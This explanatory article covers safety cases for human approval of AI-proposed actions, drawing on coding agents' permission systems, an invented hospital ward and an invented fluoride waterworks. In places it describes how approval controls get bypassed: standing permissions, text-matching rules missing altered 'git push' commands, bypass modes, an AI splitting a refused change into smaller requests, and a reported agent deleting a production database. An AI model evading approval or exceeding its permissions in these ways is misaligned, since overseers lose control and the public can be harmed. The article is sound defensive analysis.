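# Safety cases for human approval of actions proposed by AI systems

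## What is a staged approval control, and what is a safety case?

A staged approval control requires a person to approve each action an AI system proposes before it takes effect. Software often checks the proposal first. The control is common in coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and it would suit a hospital program that suggests drug doses for a pharmacist to confirm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms for decades. A safety case for an AI system with an approval step must include an estimate of how much safety the approver adds, and evidence for that estimate.

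### From proposal to execution

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free some disk space, and the agent decides to delete a folder. The agent writes the command as a proposal, which the program around the agent holds instead of running. The program may then pass the proposal to an automated screen, which is software that blocks some proposals and lets others through. Next, the program makes a request by showing the command to a person, the reviewer, perhaps with the agent's reason for it. The reviewer approves or refuses, and the program runs the command only after approval. If the folder turns out to have been needed, somebody can restore it from a backup, if one exists, but some actions can't be undone, such as posting a password on a public website.

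Real products vary this sequence. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" that runs checks in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user's own rules mostly apply first. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an allow rule lets it through, and an ask rule makes the program ask the user for approval. After that, reading files and editing files in the project folder mostly need no check. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that blocks actions it rates as destructive or as going beyond what the user asked for. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. In sessions where Anthropic's server reviews the actions, the program refuses any action for which the server returns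 no verdict.

This order limits what the reviewer can contribute. In the plain sequence, a bad command has to get past the screen and then the person. In auto mode, a command that the classifier passes runs without human review, and the user mostly hears about commands that the classifier has stopped. The user can allow many of these, which helps when the classifier has stopped a harmless command, but can't catch a bad command that the classifier missed unless an ask rule covers it.

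### Approving first, or stopping in time

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it picks one, which the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it picks an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts on its own. It always tells the person what it did at level 7, tells them only if asked at level 8, and tells them only if it decides they should know at level 9. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

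A staged approval control sits at level 5, where the system acts only if a person approves. At level 6, the system acts unless a person intervenes. If an agent proposes deleting a folder while the reviewer is away, a level 5 agent leaves the folder in place, whereas a level 6 agent will have deleted it by the time the reviewer returns. Level 5 is usually safer, but only where doing nothing is itself safe. A patient can come to harm because an urgent dose sat in a queue awaiting approval. The advantage also depends on the reviewer reading the requests. Someone who approves everything unread has, in effect, moved the system up to level 7, and reviewers do drift into this habit after a long run of good proposals.

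One product can operate at several levels. Claude Code's Manual mode is level 5 for most actions that change anything. In its "accept edits" mode, the agent changes project files without asking first and the user reviews the changes afterwards, which is closer to level 7. So a safety engineer learns very little from hearing that a product "has a human in the loop" without also knowing which mode and which actions are meant.

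### How much one approval covers

The most fine-grained control requires approval for each action. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most file edits, most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and most uses of the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the product's original settings of this kind deliberately conservative and noted the drawback that a developer can't start a large task and walk away.

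A coarser option is approval per plan. The agent studies the project and writes a plan, leaving the project's source files unchanged until the user accepts it. When accepting, the user also chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode. In auto mode, the plan may be the last thing a person reviews.

Checkpoints fall in between. The user lets most actions run and names a few that always need a person's approval, such as uploading code to a shared repository with the command "git push". These rules match the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses the same upload if the agent puts an option between "git" and "push". A safety case that relied on the checkpoint would need to address that gap, for instance with a script that inspects the whole command.

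Standing permissions, such as "always allow" and "don't ask again" buttons, let one approval cover an unlimited number of later actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve individual operations while the agent worked. They point out that "always allow" clicks silently widen what the agent may do, and that only two of the products offered any way to narrow it again. A safety case's claim that "a person approves every command" may therefore be true when the developer writes it and false a month later, without anyone having decided to change the control.

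This appears to happen often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands, and that many of these rules were broad enough to let nearly anything run. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts. Users approved 97% of the prompts they saw but rejected 39% of plans.

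Those numbers need careful interpretation because Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing the prompts. An attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of proposals if 97% were fine, and a user can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, without noticing any danger. Still, the wide gap between 3% and 39% is consistent with the idea that people engage more with a few substantial requests than with a stream of small ones.

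Wang and colleagues also reported in April that no deployed product let an AI model alone decide whether an action was safe, but this is now out of date. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans started in auto mode, where the classifier alone decides whether to run most commands that the user's rules don't cover. For those commands, the product no longer has a staged approval control. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use.

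### The parts of a safety case

A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, such as a wrong drug dose reaching a patient. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a system's safety in a particular use and setting.

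A claim is a statement that is either true or false. An argument is a connected series of claims meant to establish an overall claim. Evidence is whatever directly supports the lowest-level claims, and the ministry accepts test results, historical records, analysis and expert judgement. It also wants evidence that the people in key roles were competent for them, which for an approval step would include the reviewers. Context is the setting in which a claim is supposed to hold, such as a particular ward, set of drugs and software version. An assumption is a statement that the author takes as true without supporting it.

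Safety engineers often draw these parts as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York devised the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines its symbols:

| Symbol | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it |
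| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The setting, or the definition of a term |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left deliberately unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice the author made |

Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of". A goal may be supported by other goals or by a solution. A strategy may be supported only by goals, so an author can't cite a test report in support of a line of reasoning without stating what the report is supposed to show. No goal may support itself, directly or indirectly.

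The smallest useful example has three nodes. It concerns an invented hospital ward where an AI system proposes doses and pharmacists approve them. The top goal is "Wrong doses proposed by the AI system reach patients acceptably rarely on this ward". An arrow runs from it to a second goal, "Pharmacists refuse at least 95% of the wrong doses that the AI system proposes". Another arrow runs from the second goal to a solution, "Report of the March trial with planted wrong doses". In that trial, the hospital slipped harmless fake errors into the pharmacists' queue and counted how many they refused.

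Drawing the argument this way exposes a gap. The second goal is about a percentage and the top goal is about how often something happens, so connecting them requires knowing how many wrong doses the AI system proposes. The author could add a context note that "acceptably rarely" means no more than one a month on average, and an assumption that the system proposes at most 20 wrong doses a month. The arithmetic then works, since 5% of 20 is one. But the argument would fail if a software update raised the number of wrong proposals to 100 a month, because five would get through even with the pharmacists performing as well as before.

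SCSC says that a goal structure only documents what its author asserts, and that readers have to judge for themselves whether the support is good enough. Critics also complain that authors tend to argue towards a conclusion they already hold.

### Where safety cases came from

The idea of a safety case came mostly from accidents. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces it to the fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. According to *Regulatory reform*, an article from the safety consultancy Risktec, the nuclear industry's version appears in Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Flixborough, together with a toxic release at Seveso in Italy two years later, led to European and British rules requiring chemical plants that held large amounts of dangerous substances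 to produce a safety case.

After the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended the same duty for offshore platforms. Barrell (1992), then head of the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, described the regulations taking shape and observed that industry and legislators often look hard at their rules only after a major accident. By 2003, every British industry with major accident hazards had to provide a safety case (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003). The armed forces also use safety cases. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice across British industries to see what health care might learn.

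These laws are "goal-setting", meaning that they set the required result and the operator has to convince the regulator that its own means will achieve it. Under a prescriptive law, the operator could comply by using the means listed in the law.

### "Acceptably safe"

Regulators who ask for a safety case don't expect zero risk. British practice sorts risks into three bands. Some risks are too high for any benefit to justify, and some are so low that the regulator wouldn't normally ask for further reductions. Those in between are tolerable, which means people may take them to gain a benefit if they keep them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

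The term comes from British legislation, chiefly the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The court in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a coal mine, had already settled what "reasonably practicable" means. It held that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Because the disproportion must be gross, a precaution may still be compulsory when its burden somewhat exceeds its benefit. How large the disproportion must be is unsettled, and the Health and Safety Executive gives no single factor.

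Meeting the target of one wrong dose a month is therefore not enough for the ward. If a second pharmacist could check the ten most dangerous drugs with an hour's work a day, the hospital would have to add that check or explain why the hour was grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent. The UK Ministry of Defence asks its projects for evidence that every identified risk is both tolerable and ALARP.

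### Why a list of safeguards isn't enough

A developer might describe a coding agent's protections as an automated screen, human approval, an activity log and nightly backups. Even if all of these exist, the list doesn't show whether the agent is safe. The log only helps people find out afterwards what went wrong. Backups limit the loss of files but don't help with a leaked password. Whether human approval adds anything to the screen depends on which dangerous commands reach the reviewer and how many of those the reviewer refuses. The list lacks an argument, which the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on GSN describes as the link between the evidence and the claim that the evidence is meant to satisfy.

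Prescriptive and goal-setting laws differ in the same way. If a prescriptive rule required a person to approve every dose, the hospital would comply as soon as it installed the approval button. Under a goal-setting rule, the hospital would have to show how many wrong doses its pharmacists stop on an ordinary working day, and why they should be expected to stop as many next year.

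## What must be true for human approval to prevent a hazard?

"A person checks it first" is too vague for evidence to support or refute. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that external reviewers raised this problem with a Google DeepMind safety case, objecting that it relied on human oversight without specifying what the overseers would do in practice. A full argument needs six premises: coverage, information, detection, independence, effect and persistence.

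### An invented water treatment works

In this example, a fictional water treatment plant adds fluoride to drinking water. A small dose protects teeth, but a large one makes people ill. An AI system reads the instruments and proposes changes to the feed rate, the amount of fluoride a pump adds each hour. An operator in the control room approves or refuses each proposal, and a program called the gateway sends approved changes to the pump.

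The fluoride level is the feed rate divided by the flow of water. A pump that feeds 700 grams of fluoride an hour into 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour produces 0.7 milligrams per litre. That is the American target, and the federal limit is 4.0, according to The Richmonder's *Water regulators say Richmond’s system wasn’t set up to get accurate fluoride*. In this example, the hazard is water leaving the works with more than 4.0 milligrams of fluoride per litre.

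*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, covers computers that control physical equipment. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The invented works nominally follows this advice, since a person makes each decision.

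The top claim is that operator approval keeps dangerous overdoses caused by the AI system's proposals below one in 100 years. The claim is limited to the system's proposals because many real overdoses start some other way. The Associated Press (2020) reported that investigators blamed an overdose in Sandy, Utah, on a faulty flow switch and a pump that had been on manual since a computer upgrade. In Middletown, New York, a malfunction overfed fluoride for about five hours in November 2025, according to 1450 WKIP's *Middletown Faces Violation for Excessive Fluoride in Water* (2026). At the Lowermoor works in England in 1988, a relief tanker driver who didn't know the site delivered a chemical into the wrong tank. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists unlabelled tanks and a common key for every lock among the critical factors. None of these events began with a proposal that an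 operator could have refused, so a works needs separate safeguards against them.

A single command can still create the hazard. In Carrboro, North Carolina, in 2017, one unintended keystroke set a fluoride pump to run at 80% of its design rate, according to the local news site Chapelboro. The plant shut down, and officials said none of the water with raised fluoride reached customers.

In Goal Structuring Notation, the argument for the invented works looks like this, with indentation in place of arrows:

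- Goal 1: Operator approval keeps dangerous fluoride overdoses from the AI system's proposals below one in 100 years.
  - Context: This works, with its present staff, instruments and version of the AI system.
  - Context: A dangerous overdose means that water above 4.0 milligrams per litre leaves the works.
  - Assumption: The AI system makes no more than one dangerous proposal a year.
  - Strategy: Follow a dangerous proposal from the AI system to the pump, and argue that approval stops it often enough.
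    - Goal 2 (coverage): Every action by the AI system that could cause a dangerous overdose reaches the operator and can't run without approval.
      - Solution: Map of every route by which the AI system can affect the dose.
      - Solution: Report of attempts to change the dose without approval.
    - Goal 3 (information): Each request shows the fluoride level that the change will produce.
      - Solution: Comparison of displayed levels with laboratory samples.
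    - Goal 4 (detection): Operators refuse at least 99% of dangerous proposals.
      - Solution: Results of planted tests on ordinary shifts.
    - Goal 5 (independence): Whatever misled the AI system doesn't also mislead the operator.
      - Solution: Analysis of the instruments, data and software that both rely on.
    - Goal 6 (effect): Refusal stops the overdose in time, and refusing or waiting is itself safe.
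      - Solution: Report of timed refusal drills.
      - Solution: Test of the fallback controller.
    - Goal 7 (persistence): Goals 2 to 6 stay true as the number of proposals, the staff and the AI system change.
      - Solution: Log of changes and of the tests that staff repeated after each one.

A short formula shows how the premises combine. Let r be the number of dangerous proposals a year and u the share that run without approval. Let m be the share of the remainder that the operator misses, and f the share of refusals that fail or come too late. Then:

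overdoses per year = r × [u + (1 − u) × (m + (1 − m) × f)]

Coverage and effect are the claims that u and f, respectively, are close to zero. Detection puts an upper limit on m, and information and independence are reasons to believe that limit. Persistence is the claim that none of these values rises over time. A more attentive operator lowers only m. If 5% of dangerous changes run without approval, a works with one dangerous proposal a year can expect an overdose every 20 years, even if the operator never misses anything. The 99% in the outline meets the target only if u and f are both zero.

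Other researchers have drawn up similar lists. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives five preconditions for effective oversight: the overseer must have the right information, notice the relevant signs, interpret them correctly and be able to act, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relays an earlier proposal that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the means to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own conduct (for example, they aren't exhausted or drunk) and the motivation to do the job properly. Both lists mostly concern the overseer and the moment of decision. Neither has a separate condition for coverage, independence or persistence, which a safety case needs because it makes a claim about a whole system over years.

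All six premises are open to defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in a safety case or the step from the evidence to the claim. A safety argument gives defeasible support, which means that new information can overturn it even when all the evidence was sound (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022, *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*).

### Coverage

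The works must first identify which actions could cause an overdose. Raising the feed rate is the obvious one, but the AI system could also cause an overdose by changing the flow reading that the pump relies on or by switching the pump out of automatic control. Raising an alarm limit causes no immediate harm, but it removes a protection that the works may need later.

*Faulty flow switch and ignored alarm contribute to fluoride overdose* (Process Online, 2009) describes an accident at the North Pine works in Queensland in 2009. Staff had disabled an erratic flow switch and a high-fluoride alarm. They then shut down the treatment plant but left the fluoride dosing plant running. Two days later, an analyser went off the scale and set off an alarm, but staff assumed it was false because the treatment plant was shut. Hundreds of households received an overdose. If an AI system may propose disabling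 a switch or an alarm, human approval has to cover those proposals too.

Ten successive requests to increase the feed rate by 20% may each look modest, but together they multiply the rate by about 6.2 and raise the concentration in the water from 0.7 to 4.3 milligrams per litre. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) mentions actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous" as a reason to put limits around an agent in addition to approval. The works could cap the total change in a day, or require each request to show the rise since the last laboratory test.

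Few products send every action to a person for approval. Huang and Zhou treat deny and allow rules like Claude Code's as a general design pattern, and sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a different scheme in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

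Actions can be sorted into those that need approval and those that don't without violating coverage, because coverage concerns only the actions that could cause the hazard. But the safety case then depends on the sorting rules, and any dangerous action that an allow rule passes belongs in u, however good the operator is. Sending every action to the operator would avoid this problem, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that the reviewer may miss the one consequential action among hundreds. For the works, it would be sensible to let the AI system read instruments freely and to require approval for anything that alters a dose, a measurement or an alarm.

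**Standing permissions.** If a busy operator clicks "always allow changes of up to 20%", all ten steps to 4.3 milligrams per litre can run without anyone seeing them. Permissions that are too broad from the start have the same effect. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. They attribute the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. The works could ban standing permissions for dosing, or make them expire at the end of the shift and count every change under them towards a daily cap. If it does neither, it can no longer claim coverage once an operator grants a standing permission.

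**Bypass modes.** Industrial plants, like coding agents, have modes that skip approval, usually for good reasons such as maintenance and emergencies. For example, engineers need to run a pump by hand while they repair its controller. But bypassing approval can lead to harm, as it did in the Sandy overdose. O'Donoghue's *Report shows 239 people sickened in Utah fluoride overfeed; investigation continuing* says that Utah's Division of Drinking Water put the number of potential human exposures at 239. A safety case should list every such mode, who can switch it on, what warns staff while it is active and what switches it off. If a repair requires a bypass, operators could disconnect the AI system from the pump until the repair ends.

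**Enforcement.** A written rule that the AI system must wait for approval is weak support, because the system may break or misread it. The works needs a technical barrier. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an execution gateway that checks the format and preconditions of commands and tries them in a simulator before they reach equipment. At the works, only the gateway would hold the password to the pump controller, and it would act only on a recorded approval.

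The gateway must also carry out exactly what the operator approved. *Never the Number* (2026) proposes a general rule that a component that can make things up may influence which action somebody proposes, but never which action runs. Each confirmed request should therefore correspond to exactly one effect. If the operator approves "return fluoride to normal" and the AI system then decides what "normal" means, the operator hasn't approved a dose. The request has to state the dose as a number, and the gateway has to send that number to the pump.

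The claim that "a qualified person approves every action" supports only part of coverage. At most, it establishes that somebody competent answers the requests that reach the approval screen. It doesn't establish whether other routes to the pump exist, whether "every action" includes changes to alarms and measurements, whether one click covers later actions, or whether the pump receives what the person approved. These points depend mainly on wiring, passwords and settings, so the operator's qualifications don't settle them. Competence does matter elsewhere in the argument, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act calls for competence, training, authority and support in oversight roles.

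The best evidence for coverage therefore comes from engineers trying to make changes without approval. They would test each mapped route, including during a restart and with the approval screen offline. In operation, a program could check every change at the pump for a matching approval record. One unmatched change would defeat the claim until somebody explained it. A log with no unmatched changes would still be weak evidence if it recorded only changes that passed through the gateway.

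### Information, detection and independence

The operator needs enough information on the screen to recognise a dangerous proposal. "Set pump 3 to 80%" is accurate but gives the operator little help in judging the danger, because the resulting fluoride level also depends on the flow. The request should show the current fluoride level, the predicted level after the change and the limit. Staff can test this premise by comparing the predicted levels with laboratory samples.

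A missing or poorly placed instrument would defeat it. In Richmond, Virginia, fluoride rose in April 2025 while workers installed a new pump. The city said the level never exceeded 4.0 milligrams per litre, but state regulators wanted a corrected statement because officials couldn't be sure how high it had gone, The Richmonder reported. Plant staff also didn't notify the state health department within the required 24 hours, according to the City of Richmond's *Installation of new pump led to increased fluoridation levels*. The authorities learned of the Middletown overfeed a month late. These gaps also weaken any argument from a clean history, because a plant that can't measure its overdoses, or doesn't report them, will appear to have had few.

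Operators often install better instruments after an accident. In 2015, a chlorine overdose in Gloucester, New South Wales, left tap water tasting of bleach. The investigation led to a continuous chlorine analyser with alarms and to extra daily checks of how much chemical remained in storage, according to the NSW Department of Planning and Environment's *Managing a chemical overdose incident* (2022).

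Detection is the claim that operators refuse a stated share of dangerous proposals. The most direct support comes from planted tests, like the fake wrong doses in the hospital example. The tests have to resemble the AI system's real errors and reach operators on ordinary shifts, including the last hour of the night. If operators can tell a test from a real proposal, the result measures how they behave when tested and may not show much about how they behave the rest of the year. Experience with the equipment can also count against detection, as it did when it gave the Queensland staff a plausible reason to dismiss a true alarm.

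Independence matters because a competent, attentive operator may still make the same mistake as the AI system. At a waterworks in Oxford, Massachusetts, a faulty valve released about eight gallons of undiluted potassium hydroxide into a pipe. The pH probe, which measures acidity, failed to detect the change, according to WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation*. Investigators found a pH of 10 at a customer's home, where 7 to 7.5 was normal. If an AI system and an operator had both relied on that probe, the operator's approval would have added no protection. A second instrument on a separate circuit would support independence. CISA also recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses. A written explanation from the AI system could undermine independence if operators judge the explanation instead of the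 dose.

### Effect

A refusal helps only if it comes before the harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that if an agent takes an irreversible step before it asks, "the interaction is notification rather than control". At the works, the step becomes irreversible when the water leaves for the town. After that, staff can warn people and flush the pipes, but they can't recall the water. In Gloucester, the local pub served heavily chlorinated water through its drinks mixer and ice machine before anybody there knew about the problem.

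The plant's layout is therefore part of the argument. If treated water spends two hours in a storage tank, an operator who realizes an approval was wrong has up to two hours to close the outlet, but if the water flows straight into the mains, the approval can't be undone. The tank would count as a separate safeguard and need its own evidence, because it works only if somebody notices the mistake.

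The operator must have enough time to notice problems and think through each proposal. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. An operator who needs four minutes to check a proposal properly can check at most 120 in an eight-hour shift, even while doing nothing else. If the AI system sends 200, the operator has to let some wait or check them less carefully.

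How a gateway handles unanswered requests is a design decision with large consequences. If it treats five minutes of silence as approval, the level of automation rises from 5 to 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which means the system acts unless somebody stops it.

A proposal that was safe when the AI system wrote it can be dangerous by the time it runs. Suppose the system proposes a feed of 700 grams an hour while 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour are flowing. The operator is busy and approves it 40 minutes later, after the flow has fallen to 150 cubic metres an hour. The same feed now produces a dangerous level of about 4.7 milligrams per litre. The gateway should recalculate the level just before acting, and old proposals should expire.

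Delaying or refusing an action can be as dangerous at the water works as it is for a patient who needs an urgent dose. If the flow drops and the AI system correctly proposes cutting the fluoride feed, the overdose continues while the request waits for approval. If heavy rain muddies the river and the operator refuses the system's proposal to add more chlorine, germs may survive treatment. Shutting everything down isn't always right either. The Washington State Department of Health's *Recommended Actions Following Fluoride Overfeed* (2018) recommends leaving the fluoridation system on at levels up to 4.0 milligrams per litre while operators find and correct the fault.

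The works therefore needs a safe state to fall back on when the operator refuses a proposal or doesn't answer it. For fluoride, an ordinary controller that ties the feed rate to the flow would be enough, since it would cut the feed as the flow fell without needing approval. CISA recommends such fallbacks, in which plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control. It also helps if the operator can change a proposal, for example by entering a smaller increase if the proposed one seems too large. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, can let a person change the details of an action before it runs.

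A refusal must also apply to later requests that would have the same effect. If the AI system can split a refused increase into two smaller requests and send them to the next shift, the first operator has only delayed the overdose. The gateway could attach a record of the earlier refusal to any later request that would lead to the same level.

The operator also needs authority. Gaube and colleagues list permission, skill and willingness to act among their preconditions, and note that intervening can cost money and damage reputations. An operator who expects a reprimand for interrupting the supply may approve a doubtful dose. Adding people doesn't necessarily help. In a worked example about hiring, the researchers found that two designated overseers could each leave the responsibility to the other.

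Timed drills are the natural evidence that a refusal takes effect in time. Staff would send a harmless proposal that looks dangerous through the system, have the operator refuse it and confirm that the pump's setting never changed. They would repeat the drill with the network down, with the operator away from the desk, and with a proposal that calls for a different action when refused. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring the quality of the intervention, the time and mental effort it takes, and how well the situation recovers. If the operator refused correctly but the water had already left the works, the drill would defeat the premise, even if the catch rate was high.

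### Persistence

Everything so far describes the works on the day of the tests, but conditions may change. An update to the AI system could raise its proposals from 20 a shift to 200, or change the kind of mistake it makes, so that operators look for the wrong signs. Experienced staff leave, and those who stay may lose the skill to set a dose by hand. CISA lists this loss of skill among the risks of relying on AI. Better performance can also weaken oversight. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, which found that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users reasons to provide less of it.

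The works can support persistence by deciding in advance which changes suspend the claim. It might require new planted tests before a new version of the AI system may propose doses, or before the system may continue proposing them when the workload exceeds 60 proposals a shift. A silent update by the supplier would undermine the premise, because nobody at the works would know that the test results came from a different system.

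### What templates for AI safety cases add

The six premises could apply to a hospital or a coding agent as well as a waterworks. Porter and colleagues call a general, reusable argument an argument pattern, and a safety case applies the pattern to a particular system and setting. Researchers have recently tried to supply such patterns for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and catalogues claims, arguments and types of evidence, with templates for combining them.

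The catalogue's first benefit is more exact claims. One type is the "actuation-limited" claim, for example that a system "cannot issue direct actuation commands to industrial equipment". This is a much better starting point for coverage than "a person approves every action", because it concerns what the AI system is able to do. Lee and colleagues call for inspection of the mechanism or adversarial testing to support such claims, so a year of good behaviour by the AI system wouldn't be enough. Another type limits the claim to tested conditions and, outside them, requires the system to halt, degrade or hand over to a person. The works could use it to limit the AI system to flows between, say, 500 and 1,200 cubic metres an hour.

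Human approval fits what Lee and colleagues call a barrier argument, in which several independent safeguards stand between a failure and the harm. Their example is human review that takes over if an automated filter fails. They class this reasoning as deductive, meaning that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. But one premise is that the safeguards are independent, which is often the hardest thing to show, and knowing that there are two barriers isn't enough to tell how often both will fail. A claim about one overdose in 100 years also needs what the catalogue calls a threshold-based argument, which estimates the remaining risk and compares it with a limit.

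One template suits the works less well than others because it is meant for cases with no agreed right answer. In it, the author argues that the new arrangement is no worse than the old. Lee and colleagues tried it on a system for scoring government tenders, using 200 synthetic cases. Pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and one AI reviewer 2.8%. These figures measure only agreement, and two reviewers can agree on a mistake. The works does not need to rely on such a comparison, since anyone who knows the feed rate and the flow can calculate whether a dose is dangerous.

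Their "continuous-evolution" template is more useful because its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. It supports this claim with a controlled update procedure, a comparison with the previous version, ongoing measurements that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the revised case. Lee and colleagues found that no more than about a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment, and that many claimed a system was "no worse than" another without defining the comparison or a numerical limit.

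Gaube and colleagues offer a template for the human side, in which an organisation records who oversees the system, with what authority, what signals they receive, how they decide and how they can intervene. The works could fill it in first, then use the answers as context and evidence in the safety case. Neither template can reveal a route to the pump that nobody thought to list, so the works would still need people who know the plant to look for unlisted routes.

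## How much risk reduction do other industries credit to a human check?

The safety case for the invented waterworks includes the claim that operators refuse at least 99% of dangerous proposals. Chemical and nuclear engineers have estimated the reliability of human checks for decades, and their usual figure is lower. If a chemical plant meets strict conditions, its engineers may assume that an operator deals correctly with nine alarms out of ten. That figure may not apply to a person who approves an AI system's proposals, because answering an alarm is a different task from approving a request.

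### Layer of protection analysis

Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, describe layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as a simplified method for estimating the risk of an accident scenario to within an order of magnitude. The analyst first estimates the frequency of the initiating event, which is the fault or mistake that begins the scenario, and then looks for independent protection layers. These are safeguards that can each stop the accident sequence regardless of what caused it or what the other safeguards do.

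Every layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. The risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability, so a layer that fails one time in ten makes the accident ten times rarer. The analyst then multiplies:

accidents per year = initiating events per year × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

Suppose a faulty flow switch at the waterworks starts an overfeed once every ten years. An operator who answers a high-fluoride alarm fails with probability 0.1, and an automatic cut-off with its own analyser fails with probability 0.01. The estimated overdose rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or one in 10,000 years. If the alarm and the cut-off shared an analyser, one broken instrument could disable both, so the analyst could credit only one of them. The estimate would then be one overdose in 1,000 years at best.

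According to Bridges and Clark, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, and is fast and strong enough to stop the accident. Staff must also maintain it and show that it achieves the claimed probability, and somebody must audit the records.

A human response gets less credit than many mechanical devices. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives a risk reduction factor of 10 to an operator who responds to an alarm. It gives 100 to a captive key, which staff can't remove to operate one valve until another valve is in its safe position, and 1,000 to a swinging pipe elbow that can connect to only one line at a time.

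### What an operator must do to earn a factor of ten

Bridges and Clark estimate that an operator in the best conditions would fail to respond correctly about 5% of the time, which analysts normally round up to 10%. LOPA doesn't allow a figure below 10% for a person. This is already a problem for the waterworks, whose safety case needs a miss rate of 1%.

The 10% applies only if the operator has a clear signal, such as an alarm at a set limit, explicit instructions for responding, and enough time to notice the alarm, decide and act before the accident becomes unavoidable. Bridges and colleagues want this time to be more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if somebody has to go out into the plant. They allow five minutes for the decision alone in a simple process and ten in a complex one. Under LOPA, the operator gets no credit if the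 response would require diagnosing a novel fault.

A written troubleshooting guide, ideally one click away on the control screen, should help the operator decide whether the alarm is real and find and fix the cause. Everyone who might be on duty needs training, including those covering for illness and holidays. Operators practise the response, typically once a year. The plant records the results, and an auditor checks them after the first year and usually every five years after that. Bridges and colleagues reject the belief, held by some organisations, that a procedure and a training programme are enough to claim the 0.1.

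They also report drills at three companies. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. In 98 tests of 12 different responses, nobody failed. Average times were 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, and the limits were 10 to 30 minutes.

These results support the 0.1 less firmly than they seem to. The card told the operator about the alarm, so the drills didn't measure whether anyone would have noticed it. Several responses had only five tests each, and an operator who fails one time in ten would pass all five 59% of the time. The 98 tests together are much stronger evidence, but only if the 12 responses are similar enough to pool, as the sites believed. Bridges and colleagues advise doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, but doubling makes no difference when the observed rate is zero.

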